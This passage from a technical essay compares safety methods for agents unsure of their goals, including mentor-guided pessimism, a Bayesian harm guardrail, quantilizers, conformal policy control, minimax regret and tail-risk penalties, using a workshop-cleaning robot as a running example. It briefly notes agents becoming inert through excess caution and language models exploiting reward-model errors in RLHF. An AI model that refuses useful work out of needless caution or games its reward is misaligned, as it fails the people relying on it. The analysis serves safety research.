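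The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, a "doom model" could match the real world exactly until E happens and then predict zero reward forever. Before then, the doom model predicts every observation as well as the true model does, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the doom model, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, or calls the mentor if there is none.

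Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the true model's initial probability. If w = 0.1 and c = 0.001, keeping this risk below 1% requires β = 0.999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise w and make the requirement less extreme.

The result explains how an agent could learn to treat the specimen differently from the old layout. If a mentor has cleared many workshops and continued to receive reward, the agent has evidence against models in which disturbing a layout is disastrous. It has no such evidence against models in which binning a specimen is disastrous if no specimen has ever been binned. Nobody has to tell the agent what a specimen is, or even that binning one would be bad.

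The mentor also keeps the agent from becoming inert. Once the mentor has done something harmless, the agent can do it too. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails with equal probability, although heads gives twice as much reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

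These results assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers, that real rewards never fall to zero, and that the model class can recognise the event. The mentor must also be trustworthy, since any harm the mentor causes becomes a precedent. In general, nobody can compute the agent's probabilities in a reasonable time, and the performance results don't give a time by which the agent will perform well. The agent also avoids causing beneficial events that have never happened before until a mentor has caused them.

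*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also addresses errors that nobody can repair. Its agent asks a mentor for help when a situation doesn't resemble anything in its experience. The paper proves that the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor while gradually becoming self-sufficient. It relies on an assumption called *local generalization* instead of a list of possible models. The assumption is roughly that what the agent has learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. In the workshop, relying on this assumption would be dangerous if a specimen jar looked like an ordinary jar.

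### Weighing harm against plausibility

With a cut-off, a model just inside the list counts as much as the most likely one, and a model just outside counts for nothing. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the cut-off with a trade-off between how probable a theory is and how much risk it predicts. The paper proposes a guardrail that blocks an action when its risk of harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of them correct. The correct member could be outvoted, but if the committee always followed its most worried member, a far-fetched theory could block any action. The guardrail instead picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted chance of harm, and uses that theory's prediction as the estimate of risk.

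| Theory | Probability of theory | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Risky | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Certain disaster | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

With these invented numbers, the average chance of harm is 0.064 and the worst case is 1. The rule selects the risky theory and gives an estimate of 0.50, which is too low if disaster is certain. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with independent observations from a fixed source, the estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true chance of harm, provided the true theory started with nonzero probability. The proof doesn't give the amount of data needed, which matters a great deal if the first mistake is irreversible.

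The guardrail only blocks actions, so it can still leave an agent doing nothing if every useful action looks too risky. More data also helps here, because false theories become less probable and so block fewer actions.

### Admitting only harms that ordinary behaviour keeps low

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* avoid the need to say which goals or models are plausible. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as the things a person might do and how likely each is. The agent ranks these actions by expected task reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

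Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. For actions in the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q, because the quantilizer keeps their relative probabilities and scales them up to total 1. An action on the boundary may get less than this, and all others get zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let C(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

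Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · C(a)/q = (1/q) · (expected cost of ordinary behaviour).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected hidden loss at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden loss of 0.01, the quantilizer's is at most 0.1, whatever the loss measures.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers the worst case over a limited set of hidden costs, those that average at most k under the base distribution of human actions. An opponent choosing from this set would put all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has increased by the largest factor. A quantilizer limits the damage by never multiplying any probability by more than 1/q. Carey credits Taylor with the proof that no other strategy offers a better guarantee in this setting. An agent that takes even one action people never take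 has no guarantee, because that action could be arbitrarily harmful without raising the average cost under the base distribution.

Suppose people who clear workshops leave the room alone 20% of the time, tidy part of it 40%, box everything 39% and bin everything 1%. Partial tidying earns a task reward of 0.5.

| Fraction q | Leave alone | Tidy part | Box | Bin | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
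| 1 (imitate people) | 20% | 40% | 39% | 1% | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0.822 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.000 |

At q = 0.1, the robot earns slightly more than it would by always boxing, but it has a 10% chance of destroying the specimen. That is exactly 10 times the human rate, so the bound is as tight as it can be. At q = 0.01, the robot always bins, as would an agent that only maximised task reward.

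A quantilizer chooses among the things people do, so it can't become inert unless they usually do nothing too. It also needs no penalty weight. Its bound protects specimens, because people destroy them only 1% of the time. The bound does little for the layout goal, which people defeat 80% of the time if partial tidying also disturbs the layout. The guarantee therefore depends on ordinary behaviour being acceptable, and if people routinely harm someone, a quantilizer may continue to do so.

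### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The derivation requires that hidden effects are never benefits. Suppose that 90% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the 10% with the highest task reward have a hidden cost of 9. The average hidden cost of ordinary actions is zero, so people seem to be doing no hidden harm, but a 0.1-quantilizer picks only from the harmful 10% and has an expected hidden cost of 9.

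Carey works out which strategy gives the best guarantee under other assumptions. If hidden benefits can be unlimited but hidden costs have a known ceiling, the best choice is either to maximise the task reward and accept hidden costs up to that ceiling, or to imitate people. If both can be unlimited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that the last case is the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions can have enormous good or bad effects. Quantilizing might still suit narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the agent won't make large hidden benefits rarer.

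Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately misleading rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per game. In one game, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward fell over. The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximising agents in all three games. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the hopping game, did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only test where the theoretical guarantee applied. The results don't contradict the theorem, because the quantilizers learned from samples and only approximated the ideal distribution, but they show that the guarantee doesn't ensure better performance than imitation.

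Repeated decisions are another difficulty. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of three steps with q = 0.1, it can make a harmful sequence of actions up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as people do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by having the agent choose a whole policy at once and by treating the hidden harm as an unknown penalty that adds up over the steps. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so this kind of planning isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

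*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises more practical objections. Someone has to supply a trustworthy base distribution, estimate its expected cost and choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly, as the workshop robot does between 0.1 and 0.01. And if a quantilizer improves itself or builds another agent, there is no particular reason for the new agent to be a quantilizer. A partial answer, from MIRI's announcement, is that a quantilizer will rarely hand over its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution.

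### Setting the limit from data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing how far an agent may depart from ordinary behaviour. The method starts with a safe policy and an untested, optimised one. Like a quantilizer, the agent is never more than a fixed number of times as likely to take an action as the safe policy is. The user sets an acceptable risk, such as a 5% chance of breaking a constraint, and the method uses records of the safe policy's behaviour to find that number.

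The method can estimate the risk of any cap before the agent acts, by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. Prinster and colleagues raise the cap only as long as every smaller cap they have checked also meets the limit, with an extra margin for the limited data. Simply picking the least cautious policy that looks safe would favour policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues prove that raising the cap their way keeps the expected risk within the user's limit, if the harm has a maximum size and the environment doesn't change. In the workshop, people bin everything 1% of the time, so without the extra margin, a 5% limit would allow a cap of 5, which corresponds to q = 0.2.

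In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. Since the cap always allows the safe policy, the agent can keep working even when the data don't justify departing from it.

But the method needs a record of each harm it is supposed to limit, whereas Taylor's bound also covers harms that nobody has measured. If the records of past cleanings don't show whether a specimen ended up in the bin, the method can't limit how often the robot puts one there.

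## What changes if the agent is judged by regret instead of loss?

Regret penalises an agent for the good it failed to do, so even doing nothing can be penalised. Loss measures every plan against inaction, so inaction itself always scores zero. Krakovna and colleagues deliberately built this comparison into their future-task method to stop the agent from interfering, meaning departing from its default behaviour for any reason other than its task. If the default turns out badly, they don't count the result as a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. The drawback is that the penalty never gives a robot a reason to clear the workshop.

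### Minimax regret

If g is the real goal, a plan is worth

u_g(plan) = R(plan) − λ · L_g(plan),

and its regret is the shortfall from the best plan for that goal:

regret_g(plan) = (highest u_g of any available plan) − u_g(plan).

*Minimax regret* selects the plan whose largest regret across the goals is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule in the 1950s but didn't endorse it, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012). The paper describes the rule as a game in which an opponent sees the plan and then picks the goal on which it falls furthest short of the best alternative. The opponent gains nothing by picking a goal that every plan fails equally. If a plan's largest regret is δ, no other plan would have done better by more than δ, whichever goal is real.

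L_g still includes the reference outcome, so the task is the only good thing the agent can be penalized for not doing. A designer could instead measure regret directly in attainable values. The agent would then be penalized for leaving a trapped person in a vat, but also for leaving the customer's sushi on the belt.

### The workshop robot under regret

Assume that clearing the room is worth the same whichever goal is real. With λ = 1, the plans have these values:

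| Real goal | Do nothing | Bin everything loose | Box everything | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the bench | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Collect paints | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Recover the specimen | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Find the old layout | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.1** | |

The robot boxes everything when judged by regret, because doing nothing has a regret of 1.0 if the next user wants the bench, and binning has a regret of 0.8 if the next user wants the specimen. The old layout made the worst-case loss useless, but it hardly matters here. No plan does well for a user who wants that layout, so boxing has a regret of only 0.1.

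| Penalty weight λ | Do nothing | Bin everything loose | Box everything | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.1 | Bin |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.1 | Box |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.1 | Box |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.6 | Box |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.1 | Do nothing |

Binning's largest regret comes from the specimen and equals 0.9λ − 0.1 for λ between about 0.11 and 9. It rises above boxing's 0.1 at λ = 0.22. Boxing's largest regret stays at 0.1 until λ = 1 and then grows as λ − 0.9, because leaving the old layout alone becomes clearly better for the user who wants it. Boxing's regret reaches 1.0 at λ = 1.9, and for larger λ the robot does nothing.

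An agent that minimises its maximum regret therefore protects the specimen over an 8.5-fold range of λ, compared with about 1.4-fold for an agent that minimises average loss. But the two ranges don't overlap. When λ is between about 5.6 and 8.0, the agent minimising average loss chooses boxing, while the one minimising maximum regret leaves the workshop alone.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a cleared room has some value even to the user who wants the old layout. If it has none, binning and boxing are both worth −1 to that user, and all three plans have a largest regret of 1.0. Binning and boxing then tie for almost every λ below 1, and the robot does nothing when λ is above 1, so judging by regret is hardly better than judging by worst-case loss. The assumption is reasonable if the task reward represents something like the building manager's interest in a clear room,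 but not if the robot serves only the next user.

### Comparisons with worst-case value

Two machine-learning studies suggest that outside the workshop, too, judging an agent by regret avoids some of the excess caution that comes from judging it by worst-case loss, though neither study measured side effects.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, always running to that corner gives almost the best possible average return. An opponent who chooses mazes to maximise regret would move the cheese. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available mazes. Maximising the worst-case return can fail when even the best policy does badly in some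 mazes, because those mazes dominate the worst case, much as the old layout dominates the worst-case loss. In the experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than averaging but sometimes still produced corner-seeking agents.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared the two criteria directly in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a small language model on a reward model that might be wrong, and used a separate reward model to measure the real improvement. Two standard methods that ignored the uncertainty reached peak improvements of 1.20 and 1.27. Guarding against the worst-case value reached only 0.79, while guarding against the worst-case regret reached 1.43. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, so the implementation matters as well as the criterion.

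### Asking which side effects are allowed

A robot that isn't sure what people mind can ask them, and regret can help it choose the question. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the environment by its features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent sorts them into three groups:

- *free* features, which it knows it may change
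- *locked* features, which it knows it must not change
- *unknown* features, which it treats as locked until a person says otherwise

It then looks for the best policy that never changes a locked or unknown feature. In the running example, a robot has to switch something off as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that might contain something fragile.

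Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user, so Zhang and colleagues first discard the irrelevant ones. Their algorithm finds the best policy with no unknown features locked, identifies which unknown features that policy changes, locks various combinations of them, and plans again. It repeats this until it finds no new features. In the example, one box and one door stay unchanged under all of these policies, so no answer about them could affect what the robot does.

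The agent may then ask one question about at most k of the remaining features. For each possible question, it imagines an opponent who decides which features are really free and which other question would have been best. The regret is how much more the agent could have achieved after that other question than after its own. The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the robot in the workshop doesn't know whether it may move things or whether it may destroy them. Boxing only moves them, while binning does both. Permission to destroy things is useless without permission to move them, so asking about destroying could leave the robot 0.9 worse off than asking about moving. It asks about moving, then boxes everything if the answer is yes and leaves the room alone if not. The robot needs no penalty weight, and a user who wants the old layout can refuse.

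Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random 6 × 6 grids, each with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. The robot always had a safe route along the edge, but it was usually slow. They scored each question by its maximum regret, from 0 for the best possible question to 1 for a useless one. Their algorithm always matched an exhaustive search and was much faster as k grew. A greedy method, which builds up the question a few features at a time, did nearly as well when k was small. The gap was largest with ten relevant carpets and questions about four of them. With questions about nearly all the carpets, even random choices worked well.

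These tests measured the quality of the questions. Safety comes from the ban on changing unknown features, so a badly chosen question can't cause a side effect, though it can waste the user's time. The ban can leave the agent unable to do its task. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers that case. Its agent asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

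### The cost of computing regret

Minimax regret is harder to compute than worst-case loss, because the agent needs to know how well the best policy for each goal would do. The extra computation is manageable if the list of goals is short, the dynamics are known and the agent may randomise. The designer then solves one ordinary planning problem per goal, followed by a single linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

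If the designer gives ranges for the rewards, infinitely many reward functions are possible. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that finding the minimax-regret strategy is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is also NP-hard for a finite list of possible environments if the agent must follow a single policy without randomising.

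The opponent only needs to choose its rival from the *nondominated* policies, those that are best for at least one possible reward function, so ignoring all other rivals reduces the work. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, found that the number of nondominated policies depends mostly on how many separate quantities in the reward are uncertain. The table gives averages for problems with 64 states.

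| Uncertain quantities in the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies is often enough to approximate minimax regret. In problems with 256 states and six uncertain quantities, the first 500 policies brought the error below 2%. These tests were far smaller than the problem facing a designer who wants to protect thousands of independent goals.

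Regret can also show which uncertainty matters. Regan and Boutilier tested this on random problems with 50 unknown rewards, using yes-or-no questions about whether a given reward was above some value. By asking about rewards that affected either the current plan or its strongest alternative, they found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of plan.

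If the designer can learn the real goal just before the robot acts, preparing a second plan may help more than further computation. Lutz and colleagues found that going from one prepared policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. In the workshop with λ = 1, a robot that can choose between binning and boxing once it knows the next user's goal has zero regret.

### Plans that nobody would choose

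The most serious logical objection to minimax regret is that adding a plan the robot will not choose can change its choice among the other plans. Suppose the robot could also steam-clean the workshop around the objects, which earns a task reward of 0.8 and leaves everything in place but ruins the paints.

| Largest regret, λ = 1 | Do nothing | Bin | Box | Steam-clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the steam cleaner | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
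| With the steam cleaner | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The robot now puts the specimen in the bin. It rejects steam-cleaning, which has the largest regret of all, but steam-cleaning would have been worth 0.8 to the user who wants the old layout. That raises boxing's regret for this user from 0.1 to 0.9. Boxing and binning themselves have not changed, and if the robot minimized average or worst-case loss, adding a plan it rejects would not change its choice between them.

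Judging an agent by what it could have done is a reasonable way to assign blame, and a defender of regret could reply that this makes new options relevant. But a new option is still a poor reason to destroy the specimen. Because regret depends on the available options, a designer who tests a robot with one set of plans also can't rely on the result when the robot learns a new plan. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes a similar point about policies for allocating hearts. A regret bound for one set of feasible policies generally doesn't hold for another, which is one reason the paper estimates each person's utilities instead.

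### Probabilities and implausible goals

Like the worst-case loss, the largest regret ignores probabilities. Averaging the regrets would take the probabilities into account, but it would also remove the difference between regret and loss:

Σ P(g) · regret_g(plan) = Σ P(g) · (best u_g) − Σ P(g) · u_g(plan).

The first sum on the right is the same for every plan, so minimising the average regret means maximising the average value. At λ = 1, the robot would go back to binning. Using regret can change the choice of plan only under a maximum or some other rule that isn't a plain average.

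Implausible goals can still decide the outcome under regret. Suppose the designer adds someone who objects only to putting things in boxes. Binning is worth 1.0 to this person and boxing −0.1, so boxing has a regret of 1.1 and the robot bins everything. If every conceivable goal counts, each plan has a goal that penalizes only that plan. Binning's largest regret is then λ − 0.1 and boxing's is λ + 0.1, so the robot bins everything when λ is below 1.1 and does nothing when it is higher. Using regret removes the influence of goals that no useful plan can satisfy, but not of strange goals that one plan satisfies and another doesn't, so the designer still needs a plausible set of goals.

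Allowing the robot to randomise causes another problem. At λ = 1, it can reduce its largest regret from 0.1 to 0.089 by binning with probability 1/9 and boxing otherwise. This makes the regret equal across all four goals, but it also creates an 11% chance of destroying the specimen. Wang and colleagues found an extreme form of this hedging. As they allow for larger errors in the reward model, the regret-minimising policy approaches choosing uniformly at random among all possible responses, including bad ones.

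### Regret against a trusted baseline

A designer can avoid the problem that added plans cause by comparing each plan with one fixed policy instead of the best available one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider an organisation, such as a hospital, that wants to replace its current policy without risking worse results. For each candidate policy, they find the smallest improvement over the current policy across all the models that might be true, then choose the candidate for which this is largest. The current policy's improvement over itself is zero, so the chosen policy can't do worse than the current one under any of those models.

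Petrik and colleagues compare the new and old policies under the same model. The usual test instead compares a pessimistic estimate for the new policy with an optimistic one for the old. That test is so strict that, with enough uncertainty, the old policy can fail it when compared with itself.

They were uncertain about how the environment responds to actions, but the same comparison works for uncertain goals. The table shows each plan's smallest improvement over three possible baselines, again with λ = 1.

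| Trusted baseline | Do nothing | Bin | Box | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | Tie between nothing and binning |
| Bin everything loose | −1.0 | 0 | −0.1 | Bin |
| Box everything | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | Box |

The first row is equivalent to using the worst-case loss. Doing nothing is worth 0 under every goal, so the smallest improvement over it is R − λ · (largest loss). The worst-case penalty therefore makes an agent do nothing partly because it uses doing nothing as the baseline. If the baseline is a policy that does the task, the agent can always do at least that.

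But the guarantee is only as good as the baseline. If people normally bin everything, the robot does too, because boxing would leave the user who wants the bench 0.1 worse off. The rule requires an improvement under every goal, so the large benefit to the specimen's owner can't make up for this. A robot using minimax regret would box, even though it leaves the user who wants the bench slightly worse off.

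Computing baseline regret can also be easier. Petrik and colleagues show that their problem is NP-hard in general, but solvable in polynomial time if the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves under the baseline. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) covers the case where only the reward is uncertain. It measures the agent's return against a human demonstrator's and finds the policy with a linear program.

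## Does penalising only the worst few per cent of goals work better?

Averaging the loss over only the worst-affected goals gives rare goals more influence than averaging over all goals, and far-fetched goals less influence than using the maximum loss. In the workshop, averaging over the worst 10% of the goal distribution helps, but with the worst 5% the robot never boxes, just as with the maximum loss.

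### The quantile

The simplest way to disregard the most extreme losses is to penalise a *quantile*. The quantile at level c is the smallest number x for which

P(loss ≤ x) ≥ c.

At a level of 90%, the designer accepts any amount of harm to goals that make up 10% of the probability. People in finance call the loss at this level *value at risk*.

| Level | Quantile, bin | Quantile, box | Robot boxes |
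|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | Never |
| 91% | 1 | 0.1 | For λ between about 0.11 and 9 |
| 93% | 1 | 1 | Never |

At the 91% quantile, the robot boxes over the same range of λ as when the designer removed the old layout from the list by hand. Boxing ruins only the layout goal, whose probability of 0.08 is within the 9% that this quantile leaves out. Binning ruins goals with a total probability of 0.10, which is more than 9%. At 90%, the ruined goals are within the excluded share for both plans, and at 93% they exceed it for both. Errors in the probabilities matter as much as the choice of quantile. If the layout goal had a probability of 0.10 and the bench 0.58, the 91% quantile would be 1 for both plans.

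Brown and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding quantiles: quantiles are NP-hard to optimise, they ignore how large losses get beyond the cut-off, and they aren't *coherent*. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of two harms together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose one action ruins a goal with probability 0.06 and a second action ruins a different goal with the same probability. The 93% quantile of the loss is 0 for each action, but 1 for the two together, because they ruin 12% of the distribution. A robot that checked its actions one at a time would calculate no penalty for either.

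Quantiles are still useful in planning. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studied percentile criteria for agents that are unsure of the rewards or of how the environment behaves. These criteria lie between an optimistic and a pessimistic view of the unknowns. Delage and Mannor could solve some forms of the problem efficiently but found others intractable. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) explains why it helps to have a return that a policy will reach with high confidence. Disappointment after deployment is less likely, and if that return is too low, people can gather more data or switch to another strategy. For side effects, though, the designer is often most worried about the harm beyond the cut-off.

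### The tail average

The *tail average* includes that harm. The designer picks a share α of the goal distribution, takes goals in order from the largest loss down until their probabilities add up to α, and averages their losses. If the last goal would push the total past α, only the part of its probability needed to reach α counts.

For α = 0.1, the worst tenth under binning consists of the layout goal and the specimen goal, both with a loss of 1, so the tail average is 1. Under boxing, the layout goal fills 0.08 of the tail with a loss of 1, and goals with a loss of 0.1 fill the remaining 0.02:

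(0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 0.82.

Binning therefore scores 1 − λ and boxing scores 0.9 − 0.82λ, and the robot boxes for λ between about 0.56 and 1.10. This range depends on the tail size.

| Worst share α | Bin | Box | Robot boxes for λ between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 0.130 | 0.112 | 5.6 and 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.260 | 0.224 | 2.8 and 4.0 |
| 20% | 0.550 | 0.460 | 1.1 and 2.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.820 | 0.56 and 1.10 |
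| 9% | 1 | 0.900 | Never |
| 8% or less (the maximum) | 1 | 1 | Never |

The tail average equals the plain average when α is 100%. It equals the maximum loss when α is no larger than the probability of the worst-affected goal, which is 8% for boxing.

Shrinking the tail from 100% to 40% of goals has the same effect as raising λ. Every goal with any loss is still in the tail, so both penalties grow in proportion to 1/α. Below 40%, the small nuisance to people who want the paints starts to drop out. That nuisance is the same for both plans, so including it only raised the penalty for acting. With the worst 10%, the upper limit on λ is twice the lower limit, compared with 1.4 times for the average over all goals.

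At 9%, boxing scores 0.9 × (1 − λ), which is below binning's score when λ is less than 1 and below zero when it is more. The layout goal takes up almost the whole tail, leaving too little room for the specimen. The tail helps only if it is larger than the total probability of the goals that any useful plan defeats. But a designer who can estimate that total can probably name the goals too, and removing the layout goal by hand gave an 81-fold range of λ instead of a twofold one.

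The common definition of the tail average as the mean of everything beyond the quantile works only for continuous distributions. For boxing, the 90% quantile is 0.1. The losses strictly above it average 1, and the losses at or above it average 0.28, but neither number is the average of the worst tenth. Brown and colleagues use a formula that also works for a list of separate goals. For losses, it is

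tail average = the smallest value of σ + (1/α) · E[max(0, loss − σ)] over all numbers σ,

where E is the average over the goal distribution. With σ = 0.1, boxing gives 0.1 + 10 × 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.82. No other σ gives less. The formula is convenient for computation because it lets standard software search for σ and the plan at the same time.

### An opponent with limited power over the probabilities

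The tail average can also be read as a worst case over goal distributions. Suppose an opponent may replace the designer's probabilities P(g) with new ones Q(g), but can't multiply any of them by more than 1/α:

Q(g) ≤ P(g)/α.

To maximise the expected loss Σ Q(g) · L_g, the opponent raises the probability of the goal with the largest loss to its limit, then does the same for the goal with the next largest loss, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. These goals had a total probability of α under P. The expected loss is therefore the sum of P(g) · L_g over the worst share α, divided by α, which is the tail average.

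For boxing with α = 0.1, the opponent raises the probability of the layout goal from 0.08 to 0.8. They can place the remaining 0.2 only on goals with a loss of 0.1 or less, so the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, as before. Quantilizers use the same kind of cap, but on the agent's probability of taking each action.

The cap limits how much an implausible goal can add to the penalty. With α = 0.1, a goal with a probability of 0.001 can have a weight of at most 0.01, so it adds at most 0.01. If the goal of making the task fail has that probability, it hardly changes the agent's behaviour, whereas it made the agent inert under the worst-case penalty.

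The same cap also limits protection for rare goals that deserve it. At λ = 1, the probability that the user wants the specimen has to be above about 0.011 for the worst-10% average to save it, compared with 0.11 for the plain average. A specimen that one user in a thousand wants would still be thrown away unless the stakes were higher than the 0-to-1 scale allows.

Probabilities that are merely inaccurate do less damage under the tail average than under the ordinary average. If no goal's true probability is more than 1/α times the designer's estimate, the true expected loss can't exceed the tail average. For example, if 15% of users want the specimen and the designer assumed 2%, the estimate is too low by a factor of 7.5, within the factor of 10 that the worst-10% average allows. However, the guarantee can be very loose. If the share of users wanting the bench is 13 percentage points lower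 to compensate, boxing has a true expected loss of 0.125, far below its tail average of 0.82.

A goal assigned zero probability stays at zero when multiplied by 10, so small samples are a problem again. In a sample of ten equally weighted goals, the worst 10% is a single goal, so the tail average is the largest loss in the sample. Most such samples don't include the specimen goal, and in those it gets no weight.

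If implausible goals that every useful plan defeats, such as Krakovna's air-molecule goals, together make up at least 10% of the distribution, the worst-10% average reaches its maximum of 1 for every useful plan, and the penalty can't distinguish between them. A designer can therefore use the tail average to handle a few strange goals, but still has to choose the rest of the distribution carefully.

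Opponents of this kind also appear in other planning research. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy with the highest expected reward under the most adversarial distribution consistent with what the planner already knows. They reduce this to a standard robust planning problem, which is solvable in polynomial time under mild conditions. So guarding against a set of distributions needn't be much harder than guarding against a set of individual possibilities.

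### An opponent who pays for changing the probabilities

An alternative to a sharp cap is to let the opponent choose any distribution but penalise them for moving away from the designer's. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. In RLHF, a model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model that scores its responses. To counter this, the paper treats each score as a probability distribution over possible values and lowers the reward when the values are spread out.

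Their formula carries over if losses take the place of rewards, with the sign reversed. The charge is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(g) · log(Q(g)/P(g)).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The opponent maximises

Σ Q(g) · L_g − (1/β) · KL(Q, P),

where a larger β makes changes cheaper. (Hahami and colleagues define β the other way round, as the price itself.)

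At the best Q, the opponent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one goal to another. This requires L_g − (1/β) · log(Q(g)/P(g)) to be the same number for every goal. Solving for Q gives

Q(g) = P(g) · exp(β · L_g) / Z, with Z = E[exp(β × loss)].

The opponent thus raises each goal's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, and divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this Q back into the expression above cancels the losses and leaves

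penalty = (1/β) · log E[exp(β × loss)].

As β approaches 0, the opponent's changes to the goals' probabilities shrink to zero and the penalty approaches the average over goals. As β grows without limit, the penalty approaches the maximum over all goals with a positive probability.

For binning with β = 1, the expectation is 0.6 + 0.3 × e^0.1 + 0.1 × e ≈ 1.203, and its logarithm is 0.185.

| β | Bin | Box | Robot boxes for λ between |
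|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the average) | 0.130 | 0.112 | 5.6 and 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.158 | 3.7 and 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.323 | 2.3 and 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.513 | Never |
| Very large (the maximum) | 1 | 1 | Never |

At β = 1, the upper limit is about 1.5 times the lower one, hardly better than with the average. At β = 5, the opponent raises the layout goal's probability from 0.08 to 0.91 when the robot boxes, so the specimen adds too little to the difference between the two plans' penalties. Binning still has the higher penalty, but when λ is large enough for that to matter, doing nothing scores better than either plan.

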